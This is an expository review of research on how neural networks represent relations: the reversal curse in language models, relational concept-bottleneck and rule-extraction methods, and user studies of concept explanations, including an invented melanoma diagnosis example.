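A language model that learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space may be unable to answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?", although a person who learned the same fact could. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given a description, the model supplied the name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

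They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for the parent's child, it gave the right name for only 33% of those parents. For example, it named Tom Cruise's mother but didn't name her son when asked. This result is less conclusive because the team didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have been declining to discuss private individuals.

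The reversal curse affects facts a model has learned in training. Models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they can apply the inverse relation. On an inferential-role view of concepts, a model that applies the inverse relation only to facts in the prompt has at best a partial grasp of the concept "mother".

The popular description "A is B, so B is A" is also misleading. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid test of reversal needs the inverse relation. "Alice's husband is Bob" should become "Bob's wife is Alice", because swapping only the names would give "Bob's husband is Alice", which is false.

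Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forward and reversed, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to how models represent the entities a relation connects. They trained small transformers on facts about made-up entities, giving many facts in both directions but the test facts in only one. The models learned to reverse the test facts when every entity had its own vector, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, but ordinary training failed when they had to work from two-part names. Wang and Sun suggest that a model represents a person differently as the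 subject of a sentence and as the answer to be predicted, and that learning about one person disturbs what it has learned about others with similar names. If so, the model can learn the inverse relation but doesn't link both facts to the same person.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the curse with a very simple model, whose weights amount to a table of links between names. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the link from Alice to Bob but leaves Bob linked equally to all the wives. If the training data also includes statements that link each name to itself, the model learns the link from Bob to Alice too. This happens because training favours simple tables, and the simplest one that contains the links Alice–Alice, Bob–Bob and Alice–Bob also contains Bob–Alice.

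With this method, a real model with one billion parameters answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. The successful version used statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which train the model to produce Alice's name after the word "wife". Plain statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work. Accuracy fell from near 100% for names of one token to 10% for names of three. Some of the remaining errors came from a shortcut, in which the model answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

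Even a model that answers in both directions may not have a single representation of the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, which sometimes required predicting the name that comes first in a fact from the rest. On the fictional celebrities, this raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 86% for BERT and 45% for Gemma-3 4B. If the training never hid the name that comes first, accuracy fell to zero. The models therefore had to be trained to predict that name, although not in the reversed wording.

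Inside these models, the vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a probe couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to a different fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. This conclusion calls for caution because they recorded the vectors just before the model answered, and the two directions have different answers, so some distance between the vectors is expected. The probe also looked only for linear patterns.

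Separate storage would explain why editing a fact after training can change it in one direction and leave the reverse unchanged, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports. The paper also notes that reversal failures persist in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text.

### Class hierarchies

Class membership is harder to reverse than marriage, because a class has many members. The question "What type of animal is a dog?" has one natural answer, mammal, but "Which animals are mammals?" has thousands. Wang and Sun avoided this problem by using only one-to-one relations.

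One of Coda-Forno and colleagues' benchmarks is a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, in which "gruds" (dogs) are a type of "abmes" (mammals). Models given ordinary training again answered almost no reversed questions correctly, while models trained with hidden words did better. These questions test single links, so to show that a model represents the whole hierarchy, researchers would also have to test whether it combines links. For example, a model that learns that gruds are abmes and that all abmes are warm-blooded should conclude that gruds are warm-blooded.

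### Whether a stored relation is correct

The neurons and the recombined maps suggest that language models handle some relations partly separately from the things they connect, but those relations may still be wrong. Hernandez and colleagues tested their maps only on facts the model already got right (4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples for GPT-J). High LRE faithfulness therefore shows that the model treats those facts uniformly, but doesn't measure how many facts it has wrong.

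A map can also describe a stereotype, since seven of the 47 relations record social biases, such as linking "doctor" to "man". Such a link may match the text the model learned from and still be false about doctors.

A language model can also store a relation correctly and still answer incorrectly. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J misleading prompts, such as one that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for the capital. The model's top answer to such prompts was correct only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the model's vectors for the subject, the top answer was correct 54% of the time and the correct answer was among the top three 71% of the time.

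A comparison with an outside reference, like the one Boudourides attempted with encyclopedias, should therefore include facts the model gets wrong, questions asked in both directions when the reverse question has a definite answer, and questions about invented subjects, which the model should decline to answer.

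## Models built to represent relations explicitly

The networks discussed so far learned relations from examples, and researchers then had to look for those relations in the trained networks. Researchers can instead write the relations down, either to describe what a trained network does or to build them into a model. A description should include the relations the network relies on, even if they are false, whereas relations built into a model should be true because its answers will depend on them.

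### Reading relations out of a trained network

CoReX describes an image classifier using logical rules about concepts and their positions. Finzel and colleagues illustrate it with a network that distinguishes teapots from vases.

1. The network labels a set of images. CoReX tries to explain these labels, whether or not they are right.
2. A method called concept relevance propagation works backwards from the output and calculates how much each filter in the last convolutional layer contributed to the label. A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image, and CoReX treats each one as a concept.
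3. CoReX keeps the filters whose contribution exceeds a threshold and outlines the region where each one matters.
4. It works out the spatial relations between these regions, such as "above", "right of" and "touches".
5. A rule-learning program searches for combinations of these facts that hold for images labelled "teapot" and not for the others. One such rule is that an image shows a teapot if it contains a spout to the right of a handle.

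In the biomedical test, a network classified 28-pixel-wide images of colon tissue as cancerous or healthy. The rules gave the same label as the network for 99.8% of 496 test images. However, the rules for the training images used six filters and those for the test images used seven, so the team seems to have learned separate rules for each set and checked them on the images they were learned from. If so, the agreement shows that rules can summarise the network's labels, but not that they would predict its labels for new images.

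In a second test, the team checked whether the network needed the filters in the rules. They first switched off 1,367 filters that CoReX had classed as irrelevant, which left the network with an F1 score of 0.937. (F1 combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect.) Switching off the seven filters in the rules as well made no difference. Either the network didn't depend on those seven filters or others could replace them, so it is doubtful that the rules describe how the network recognises cancer.

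The method did much better on a set of faces, some normal and some with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Switching off the 31 filters in the rules lowered F1 from 0.992 to 0.669. Both kinds of face contain the same parts, so a network can separate them only by how the parts are arranged. With the tissue images, a network might instead recognize cancerous tissue by its texture alone. The team did not compare these rules with concept-only rules on either set of images, so the results don't show how much the relations add.

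Many of the rules are also hard to understand. One rule, which covers 62 of the 250 normal faces in the test set, classifies an image as a face if concept 282 is above concept 396. Readers can't know what this rule relates until someone has looked at examples and named the two filters.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, extract a different relation, a hierarchy of general and specific concepts. Their "concept foundation model" uses CLIP's vectors for individual image patches, smoothed so that similar regions get similar vectors. A sparse autoencoder breaks these down into concepts, which the model then names automatically. Concept *u* counts as a parent of concept *v* if *u* is nearly always active in the patches where *v* is. The team measures this by

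C(*u*, *v*) = (total activity of *v* in patches where *u* is also active) / (total activity of *v*).

Suppose "turtle shell" is active to the same degree in each of 100 patches, and "turtle" is active in 95 of them. The score for "turtle" as the parent is 0.95. If "turtle" is active in 400 patches in total, the score for "turtle shell" as the parent is 95/400, or 0.24. With a threshold of 0.9, "turtle" becomes the parent of "turtle shell".

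The same calculation would make "turtle" the parent of "leatherback turtle", although a leatherback is a kind of turtle and a shell is part of one. Wittenmayer and colleagues intend the links to cover both relations, but a user has to work out from the names which one holds. The team also warns that counting over whole images could link "cow" to "field" just because cows often stand in fields. Counting over patches reduces this risk but can't remove links between things that always share a patch.

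Five crowd workers rated the links for each of roughly 1,000 concepts, and the team reports that the links were accurate. The scale ran from "not at all related" to "fully related", so a high rating doesn't confirm that one concept is the parent of the other. The model also uses the links to name the concepts, which could make a wrong link look more plausible.

### Restricting which concepts can influence each other

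*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes CREAM, a concept bottleneck model with relations built in. The designer draws a graph with arrows between concepts and from concepts to answers. The model gives each concept its own share of the image features and sets to zero every connection the graph doesn't allow. A concept's prediction can then depend only on its own features and those of its parents in the graph, and each answer only on the concepts that point to it. For concepts that exclude one another, the model produces probabilities that add up to one.

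A designer can add a side channel that passes other image features to the answer. Switching this channel off at random during training makes the model less likely to answer without using the concepts.

The most informative test used small pictures of ten types of clothing and accessories. The concepts form a hierarchy in which "clothes" leads to "tops" and "tops" leads to T-shirt, pullover and shirt. These three types have identical concepts, as do sandals, trainers and ankle boots. Even a model that gets every concept right can therefore get only one type right in each group, plus the four remaining types, so the maximum accuracy is 60%.

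| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7% |
| Classifier given the true concepts | 60.0% |
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 91.2% |
| CREAM without a side channel | 57.1% |
| CREAM with a side channel | 92.4% |

The standard model exceeds the maximum by 31 points, a clear sign of leakage, while CREAM without a side channel stays below it. To find out which relations accounted for the difference, the team added one type to the model at a time, with and without the rule that some concepts exclude one another.

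| Relations built in | Accuracy without exclusion | Accuracy with exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Between concepts only | 90.3% | 67.6% |
| From concepts to answers only | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Both | 57.4% | 57.1% |

The arrows from concepts to answers were enough to remove the excess accuracy, and adding relations between concepts then made no difference. Without those arrows, exclusion accounted for most of the effect of the relations between concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues conclude that CREAM avoids leakage here, but their measure counts only accuracy above 60%. A model could leak information and still score below 60% if it made enough other mistakes.

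On other data, the graph changed accuracy only slightly. CREAM with a side channel scored 72.9% on bird species, against 73.8% for the standard model, and 80.9% on detecting smiles, against 79.3%. CREAM predicted the birds' attributes better than the standard model (86.8% against 80.9%), but a model that predicts each concept using the previous ones reached 94.2%.

The graph is more useful for corrections. Unlike a standard bottleneck, CREAM can pass a correction from one concept to another, so correcting "clothes" also updates "tops". This requires a simpler version of the model that uses one number per concept and is slightly less accurate. A user also has fewer concepts to check, because only six of the eight clothing concepts feed directly into the answer.

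None of these results shows that the graphs are right. For birds, the team assumed that all colours are related to one another, that all patterns are too, and that every attribute is relevant to every species, so the graph rules out very little. The graph for smiles has arrows from "high cheekbones" and "narrow eyes" to "smiling". If those arrows stood for causes, they would point the wrong way, because smiling lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes. The team avoids this problem by treating causation only as an analogy.

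### Causal versions

Kalampalikis and colleagues compared CREAM with two designs that do aim to represent causes. Causal concept graph models, by Gabriele Dominici and colleagues, can use a supplied graph or learn one from the data. Causally reliable concept bottleneck models, by Giovanni De Felice and colleagues, need a graph without loops and use linear relationships.

| | Clothing | Smiles |
|---|---|---|
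| Causal concept graph, supplied | 90.7% | 81.5% |
| Causal concept graph, discovered | 68.8% | 81.7% |
| Causally reliable model | 92.0% | 76.2% |
| CREAM with a side channel | 92.4% | 80.9% |

For clothing, the model scored 22 points lower when it discovered its own graph, with a standard deviation of nearly 15 points between runs. For smiles, discovering the graph made no difference. Corrections also had mixed effects. The causally reliable model's accuracy on smiles hardly changed until more than five of the seven concepts had the right value, and then it rose. Neither design could handle the bird data, one because it was too slow and the other because the graph for birds has links in both directions.

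These figures come from the developers of a competing model, and they measure prediction. They don't test whether an arrow corresponds to a cause.

### Recovering doubtful concepts from related ones

Explicit relations can also help correct wrong predictions. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a bottleneck model that estimates how uncertain it is about each concept and uses the more certain concepts to correct the others. The model stores co-occurrence, implication and exclusion relations in three separate tables. Each table starts from counts in the training labels, and further training adjusts it.

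1. The model predicts a probability and an uncertainty for every concept.
2. For each concept, it adds up the evidence for and against from related concepts. Each related concept counts in proportion to its probability, the strength of the relation and its reliability.
3. It divides the evidence for the concept by the total, which gives a proposed probability.
4. It moves the concept's probability part of the way towards the proposal. The move is larger if the concept is uncertain and the evidence is strong.
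5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 five or ten times, then predicts the answer. Confident predictions with little evidence from other concepts stay close to their original values.

Suppose the model's prediction for "grey tail" is uncertain. The model gives "grey wings" a probability of 0.9 and "grey back" 0.7, and their co-occurrence strengths with "grey tail" are 0.8 and 0.5. If both are fully reliable, the evidence for a grey tail is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.07, and the evidence against is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.23. The proposed probability is 1.07 / (1.07 + 0.23), or about 0.82.

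ReCBM can use exclusion, unlike Raman and colleagues' algorithm for filling in concepts by co-occurrence, so a confident prediction of "medium size" counts against "small". ReCBM's treatment of implication is less convincing. In one dataset, a successful login implies a verified password. The formula treats a successful login as evidence that the password was verified, and a failed login as equally strong evidence that it wasn't. The second inference should be much weaker, because logins also fail for other reasons.

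Sui and colleagues tested ReCBM on photographs of white blood cells (24 concepts and five cell types), the bird photographs, and artificial login records with known relations. They replaced different shares of the concept predictions, from none to all, with either the neutral value 0.5 or the opposite of the model's prediction, and marked the replaced values as unreliable. Averaged over these shares and the three datasets, ReCBM did better than five other bottleneck models.

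| | Neutral values: concepts | Neutral values: answer | Flipped values: concepts | Flipped values: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCBM | 86.6% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 57.6% |
| Best of the other models | 64.7% | 70.5% | 56.4% | 36.1% |

The comparison favours ReCBM because it was designed to use the marks and was trained on flipped, marked values. Sui and colleagues say that none of the other models fully supports such marks. Versions of ReCBM with parts removed give a better idea of what the relations contribute. These are the results with half the values replaced.

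| | Blood cells: flipped | Blood cells: neutral | Birds: flipped | Birds: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 76.0% | 95.3% | 40.1% | 67.3% |
| Without relations | 13.9% | 91.8% | 0.1% | 66.2% |
| Without reliability weights | 14.7% | 90.6% | 0.3% | 16.6% |

The figures are for the final answer. With flipped values, the model needed both the relations and the reliability weights. With neutral values, the relations raised accuracy by only one to four points, even though the model recovered many more of the concepts with them (91% instead of 64% for blood cells).

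Sui and colleagues also tested how much a person could help by flagging doubtful predictions without supplying the right values. They flipped half of the predictions, then flagged a growing share of the flipped ones as unreliable. On all three datasets, both the concepts and the answers became more accurate as they flagged more. They suggest that this would help when an expert can tell that a prediction is unreliable but doesn't know the right value.

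Setting each flagged value to 0.5 would be much simpler, though, and would probably work better. This turns the flipped case into the neutral one, so by the figures above it would give about 92% on blood cells and 66% on birds without using relations, compared with 76% and 40% for the full model with flipped values. The team also flagged only wrong predictions. For a yes-or-no concept, knowing that a prediction is wrong reveals the right value, so a fairer test would flag some correct predictions too.

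### Answering from stated relations alone

*Relational Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2026) applies the bottleneck idea to vision-language models that generate text. Such a model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but its answer may not depend on that reasoning while it still has access to the image, so the method removes the image.

1. The model sees the image and the question, and writes up to five triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "pancake – is located near – fork". It also gives each triplet an importance score from 0 to 1.
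2. The method removes the image. For each triplet separately, the model calculates the probability of every possible next word of the answer, given the question and that triplet.
3. The method multiplies these probabilities together, after raising each one to a power that depends on the triplet's importance. It chooses the most probable word and repeats the process for the next word.

For example, suppose one triplet gives "pancake" a probability of 0.8 and "eggs" 0.2, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If both triplets are equally important, the combined probabilities are about 0.62 and 0.38, so the model answers "pancake". Multiplying the probabilities favours words that fit all the triplets.

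The method needs no training. Yamaguchi and Nishida compared it with the same models answering directly, answering after written reasoning, and answering from a list of up to ten separate concepts without the image. The table shows accuracy on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs.

| What the model answers from | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-12B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 60.7% | 44.2% | 61.4% |
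| Image and written reasoning | 52.0% | 24.6% | 54.6% |
| Its own list of concepts | 46.7% | 12.6% | 45.8% |
| Its own triplets | 55.0% | 17.4% | 48.0% |
| Triplets from Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3% | 21.3% | 48.8% |
| Random triplets | 12.4% | 0.6% | 11.8% |

Triplets did better than concepts here and in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, but worse than answering directly in 16. The loss was greatest for describing images, where InternVL's score fell from 52.9 to 19.0. Yamaguchi and Nishida accept this loss in exchange for a strict bottleneck. The method is also slower, taking 7.9 seconds per question on one benchmark instead of 1.2.

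Accuracy fell with random triplets, which is good evidence that the answers depend on the triplets and that the triplets are a faithful explanation in that sense. Better triplets raised accuracy much less than random ones lowered it, adding only 0.8 points for InternVL. Because the test replaced whole triplets, it doesn't show whether the answers depend on the relation itself. If the question is which food is near the fork, the triplet "pancake – is located near – fork" already contains the answer as its subject, and the relation may contribute nothing. Changing only "near" to "far from" would test this.

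The method also can't draw conclusions that depend on more than one relation, because each calculation uses only one triplet. For example, it can't infer from "A is left of B" and "B is left of C" that A is left of C. In a small test of 100 questions, showing Qwen all the triplets at once, still without the image, raised accuracy from 53% to 59%.

In the same test, giving every triplet equal weight lowered accuracy from 53% to 38%, which Yamaguchi and Nishida take as evidence that the importance scores matter. The drop is surprising, because the formula turns scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 into weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and making these exactly equal should rarely change the answer.

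Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the quality of the explanations. It chose the triplets over the lists of concepts more than 90% of the time. It also rated both from 1 to 5. For Qwen on GQA, triplets scored 3.5 for relevance to the question and lists of concepts scored 1.1. The Faithfulness score, which covers whether an explanation describes the image accurately and whether it bears on the answer, was 3.5 for triplets and 2.4 for lists of concepts.

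### Do written relations make an explanation more trustworthy?

When a model's relations are written out, people can inspect and challenge them. A doctor can object to an arrow in CREAM's graph or to a triplet, but not to a weight in an ordinary network. Studies with human users are needed to find out whether people notice errors in the relations. Most of the evidence from these models concerns whether the output follows the stated relations, which it can do perfectly even when those relations are false.

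A person who draws the graph may get it wrong or leave something out. The robot experiments in *Measuring What Matters* showed that one wrong constraint can remove most of the benefit of corrections. A side channel makes such errors harder to notice, because it can make up for whatever the concepts and their graph miss. CREAM's 92.4% on clothing is therefore weak evidence that its graph is right.

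Kalampalikis and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs prior knowledge. They suggest reusing graphs across tasks, leaving unknown relations unrestricted, discovering graphs from data, or asking a language model for them. The 22-point loss with a discovered graph is a reason for caution about discovering graphs from data, although it comes from a different model. A graph produced by a language model would need the same checks as one produced by a person.

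Learned relations can reflect accidental correlations in the data. ReCBM's relations can be checked against a known reference only for the login records, where the six strongest it learned were all among the 14 that the team had built in. For blood cells, the strongest relations are close to definitions. One, for example, is that a cell with no type of granule does not have granules. But for birds, one of the strongest implications is that a yellow forehead means a bill shorter than the head, which presumably reflects which species are in the dataset.

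If ReCBM used this relation to repair a doubtful prediction for a yellow-headed bird with a long bill, it would push the prediction towards the wrong value, and a consistency check wouldn't catch the error. The same could happen with an unusual blood cell. Sui and colleagues plan to try relations from outside sources. These could correct such errors but would again depend on someone having the right knowledge.

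A model can also answer from triplets that are false. It writes the triplets itself, so if it misjudges which of two objects is in front, it will state the wrong relation and then answer consistently with it. GPT-5-mini's average Faithfulness scores for triplets were 3.2 to 3.6 out of 5 on GQA and 2.5 to 3.1 on the MMMU-Pro benchmark. The judge, too, can make mistakes about spatial relations.

Finzel and colleagues consider it an advantage that their rule learner is sensitive to noise. If a network relies on a mistaken relation, the learned rules should include it, and a person can then forbid that relation and see which images the rules classify differently. This works only if the rules describe what the network uses, which the colon tissue test leaves in doubt. Finzel and colleagues call for more datasets in which classification depends on relations between concepts.

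## Trusting explanations in medicine and other high-stakes decisions

Doctors diagnose some moles by a spatial relation. The skin of the palms and soles has fine ridges with furrows between them, and a harmless mole there usually shows parallel brown lines in the furrows. Lines on the ridges suggest melanoma. Both kinds of lesion can therefore contain brown lines, ridges and furrows, but the lines lie in different places.

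Dots follow a similar rule. Harmless moles may have brown dots on the ridges, where the sweat ducts open, but dots anywhere else are suspicious. *Peas Out of the Pod* (Kirtsios, Apalla and Lallas, 2021) describes a 43-year-old woman who had had a brown mark on her palm for about three years. Her doctors suspected melanoma when they examined the mark with a dermatoscope, a magnifier for skin, and the laboratory confirmed an early melanoma.

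### An illustrative case

In an invented case, a patient has a brown mark on the palm, and a diagnostic system gives this explanation: "Palm skin with ridges and furrows. Parallel brown lines. The lines lie in the furrows. Benign mole." The image does show palm skin, ridges, furrows and parallel brown lines, so the system has every concept right, but it gets the relation between the lines and the furrows wrong. The lines lie on the ridges, and the mark is a melanoma.

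That one relation can greatly change the estimated chance of melanoma. *Dermatoscopy of Neoplastic Skin Lesions* cites a study in which 38% of melanomas on palms and soles had lines on the ridges, compared with about 1% of other lesions. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 lesions on palms and soles are melanomas. About 19 of the melanomas and 10 of the other lesions will then show the ridge pattern, so a lesion with the pattern has about a 66% chance of being a melanoma, compared with about 3% for a lesion without it.

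A doctor who checks the explanation item by item will find the ridges, the furrows and the lines, and may conclude that the explanation is right. Highlighting part of the image wouldn't help much, because ridges and furrows alternate so closely that the highlighted area would cover both. The doctor has to check separately where the lines lie.

Suppose a second version of the system has separate concepts for "lines on ridges" and "lines in furrows". *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) includes both in its list of features. Each concept now contains the relation between the lines and the ridges or furrows, so when a clinician corrects the original mistake, it counts as two wrong concepts.

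Suppose the system adds 2 to its melanoma score for ridge lines, subtracts 2 for furrow lines, subtracts 0.5 in every case, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function.

| Entries passed to the second stage | Score | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Furrow lines only (the original mistake) | −2.5 | 8% |
| Both, after the clinician adds ridge lines | −0.5 | 38% |
| Ridge lines only, after the clinician also removes furrow lines | 1.5 | 82% |

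A clinician who adds "lines on ridges" may expect "lines in furrows" to disappear, since the same lines can't be in both places. In a standard concept bottleneck model, "lines in furrows" stays, and the model still classifies the melanoma as a mole. Chanda and colleagues' system instead diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, so adding "lines on ridges" would change the diagnosis only if the system had already found exactly one other melanoma feature.

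The system may never have learned to distinguish lines in the furrows of the skin from lines on the ridges. Suppose it reports "in the furrows" whenever it detects parallel lines on a palm. If 95% of palm lesions with parallel lines at the original hospital have them in the furrows, it will be right 95% of the time. At another hospital where the figure is 70%, it will be right only 70% of the time, and every mistake will make a suspicious lesion look harmless. The detectors for lines, ridges and furrows could be as accurate as before, so checking them separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

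Hospitals see different mixes of patients. According to *Dermatoscopy of Neoplastic Skin Lesions*, melanomas on palms, soles and similar skin make up more than 70% of melanomas in African Americans, 50% in Asian patients and less than 10% in white patients. These percentages don't give the risk that a particular mole is cancerous.

The ridge pattern is also a more reliable sign in some studies than in others. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* cites a Japanese study in which 86.4% of these melanomas had the pattern, and two other studies in which 53% and 60.8% did. With the Japanese figure, the chance of melanoma in a lesion without the pattern would be about 0.7% instead of 3%. A system could therefore report the relation correctly and still give the wrong conclusion at another hospital.

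The patient asks what would have changed the result. The first system's answer might be that it would have recommended removing the mark if the lines had been on the ridges. This answer describes the system accurately, but the lines were in fact on the ridges, and the patient has no way of knowing that they were.

The second system could give a worse answer. A program that searches for a different result by changing one entry at a time will find that adding ridge lines raises the probability only to 38%. The patient would then be told that ridge lines wouldn't have changed the diagnosis. That is true of the model, but the program tested a combination that can't occur on real skin.

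The same problem can arise outside medicine, as in Freiesleben's example of the loan applicant and the bird.

Even a correct statement about the lines isn't enough to make a diagnosis. *Acral lentiginous melanoma* lists harmless causes of the ridge pattern, including some drugs and bleeding under the outer layer of the skin. *Acral lentiginous melanoma in situ on the palm* reports an early melanoma with the usually harmless furrow pattern across more than 90% of its surface. Doctors therefore also use checklists such as BRAAFF, which combines the ridge and furrow patterns with four other features, including asymmetry of colours. A diagnostic procedure based on BRAAFF detects 93.1% of these melanomas with a specificity of 86.7%.

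### Do concept explanations help people decide?

Explanations are useful in such cases only if people catch the errors in them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) reports two online experiments that tested these models with people who were not recruited for their expertise. In the first, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the second, 342 distinguished two species of sparrow.

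Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model classified correctly. One group had no help, one saw the model's answer, one also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and one could change those concepts and see whether the answer changed. The table shows how often participants were right.

| | No help | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and adjustable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
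| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In both experiments, the groups that saw the model's concepts as well as its answer did not do significantly better overall than the group that saw only the answer. The model alone would have scored 80%, so people who saw its concepts did only slightly better than if they had accepted every answer.

Some results suggested a benefit. When the model misclassified an email, 68% of participants who saw fixed concepts were right, compared with 55% of those who saw only the model's answer. In the sparrow experiment, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The rest were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than the answer-only group. They may have been more careful, though Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding participants who never changed a concept made no comparable difference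 in the email experiment.

People also left most of the errors unchanged. They changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the right ones, although the team had chosen photographs in which every concept was clearly visible. For emails, where the concepts were more subjective, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones.

The concepts on the screen didn't fully explain the model's answers either. The screen showed each concept only as detected or not detected, but the model also used how strongly it had detected each one. The instructions warned participants that the same set of concepts could lead to different answers. Some concept detectors were also very poor. The one for requests to open an attachment found only 7% of such requests in the test emails, yet the model classified about 92% of emails correctly. A user could easily take that accuracy as a sign that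 the concepts were reliable.

Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the groups. Bogani and colleagues also looked at sparrows that the model had classified correctly despite getting some concepts wrong. Among people who couldn't change the concepts, each additional wrong concept reduced the estimated odds of a correct answer by 28%, though the data were also consistent with no effect. People who could change the concepts showed no such decline, and the difference between the groups was significant. Mistakes in an explanation might therefore lead people to reject a correct answer.

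The experiments don't show how people respond to relational errors. Changing one concept left the other five unchanged, and the team didn't test whether participants expected related concepts to change too.

### Trust and accuracy among dermatologists

Chanda and colleagues tested concept explanations with clinicians. Fourteen dermatologists annotated features in 3,611 images of moles and melanomas, and the team trained a network to recognise those features. The system named and outlined the features it found.

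The 116 clinicians in the study had an average accuracy of 66.2% without help and 72.3% when they saw the system's diagnosis. With explanations added, it was 73.2%, which was not a significant improvement. (These are balanced accuracies, which give melanomas and moles equal weight.) But the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%.

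Greater trust helps only if people trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. Clinicians accepted 67.9% of the system's wrong diagnoses when they saw explanations and 63.0% when they didn't. The difference wasn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so explanations could have substantially increased misplaced trust. Clinicians' trust in the system was also nearly the same whatever confidence it reported, at 6.96 out of 10 for low confidence and 6.95 for high confidence.

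A later study found a small gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with the system's diagnosis alone and then with explanations. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

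The team suggests that this study may have found a benefit where the earlier one didn't because the newer system was more accurate, participants had only one task, and they saw only the explanation in which the system was most confident. However, participants always saw the explanations on their second look at the same images, so the second look may account for some of the gain. The team considers this unlikely because doctors rarely remember medical images well. All the lesions had been biopsied and half were melanomas, so the results may not apply to a clinic where most moles are plainly harmless.

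The team also tracked where the dermatologists looked. The dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed, both with explanations (22.7 versus 16.7) and without them (19.6 versus 14.2). This suggests that they examined the cases they disagreed on more closely, but it doesn't show whether they compared the positions of features.

Other studies also suggest that people may like an explanation that doesn't protect them from trusting a wrong answer. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a written report combined with boxes marking regions of the image. Across all the types of explanation tested, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses.

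The evidence on who benefits from explanations is mixed. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most. In the 2024 dermatology study, more experienced clinicians gained slightly more, and the 2025 study found no relationship with years of experience. The same summary mentions research in which people often accepted wrong AI suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think first.

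None of these studies reports how often people noticed a wrong relation between correctly identified concepts. The 2024 study came closest, because some of its features contain a relation. It measured the overlap between the features chosen by clinicians and by the system as twice the number of shared features divided by the total length of the two lists. If a clinician lists three features, the system lists two and one feature is on both lists, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Confusing "on ridges" with "in furrows" affects this score in the same way as confusing any other two features, so an average score doesn't reveal relational errors.

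In a direct test, researchers would show clinicians the same lesion with one of three explanations: a correct one, one with a wrong concept, or one with correct concepts but a wrong relation between them. The researchers could then compare how often clinicians spotted each error and how often they accepted the accompanying diagnosis.

### What an audit of concepts covers

Researchers can also check an explanation without asking users. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that tests how a system's concepts respond to changes in the image. The paper applies it to photographs of the retina, with concepts such as lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc.

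1. The audit alters different regions of an image and records how the score for each concept changes.
2. It gives more weight to altered images that remain close to the original.
3. It trains a second model to predict the concept's score from the regions that were altered.
4. It assesses whether the concept depends on the right region, whether the second model's predictions are accurate, and whether the results remain stable and consistent.

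Mollapour and colleagues compared concepts from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, with those from a vision-language model. MedSAM was better at linking concepts to the right regions. The vision-language model did better on one test of blood vessels and was more stable under some kinds of image damage. An audit of only one concept or one kind of damage could therefore have favoured either system, depending on which was tested.

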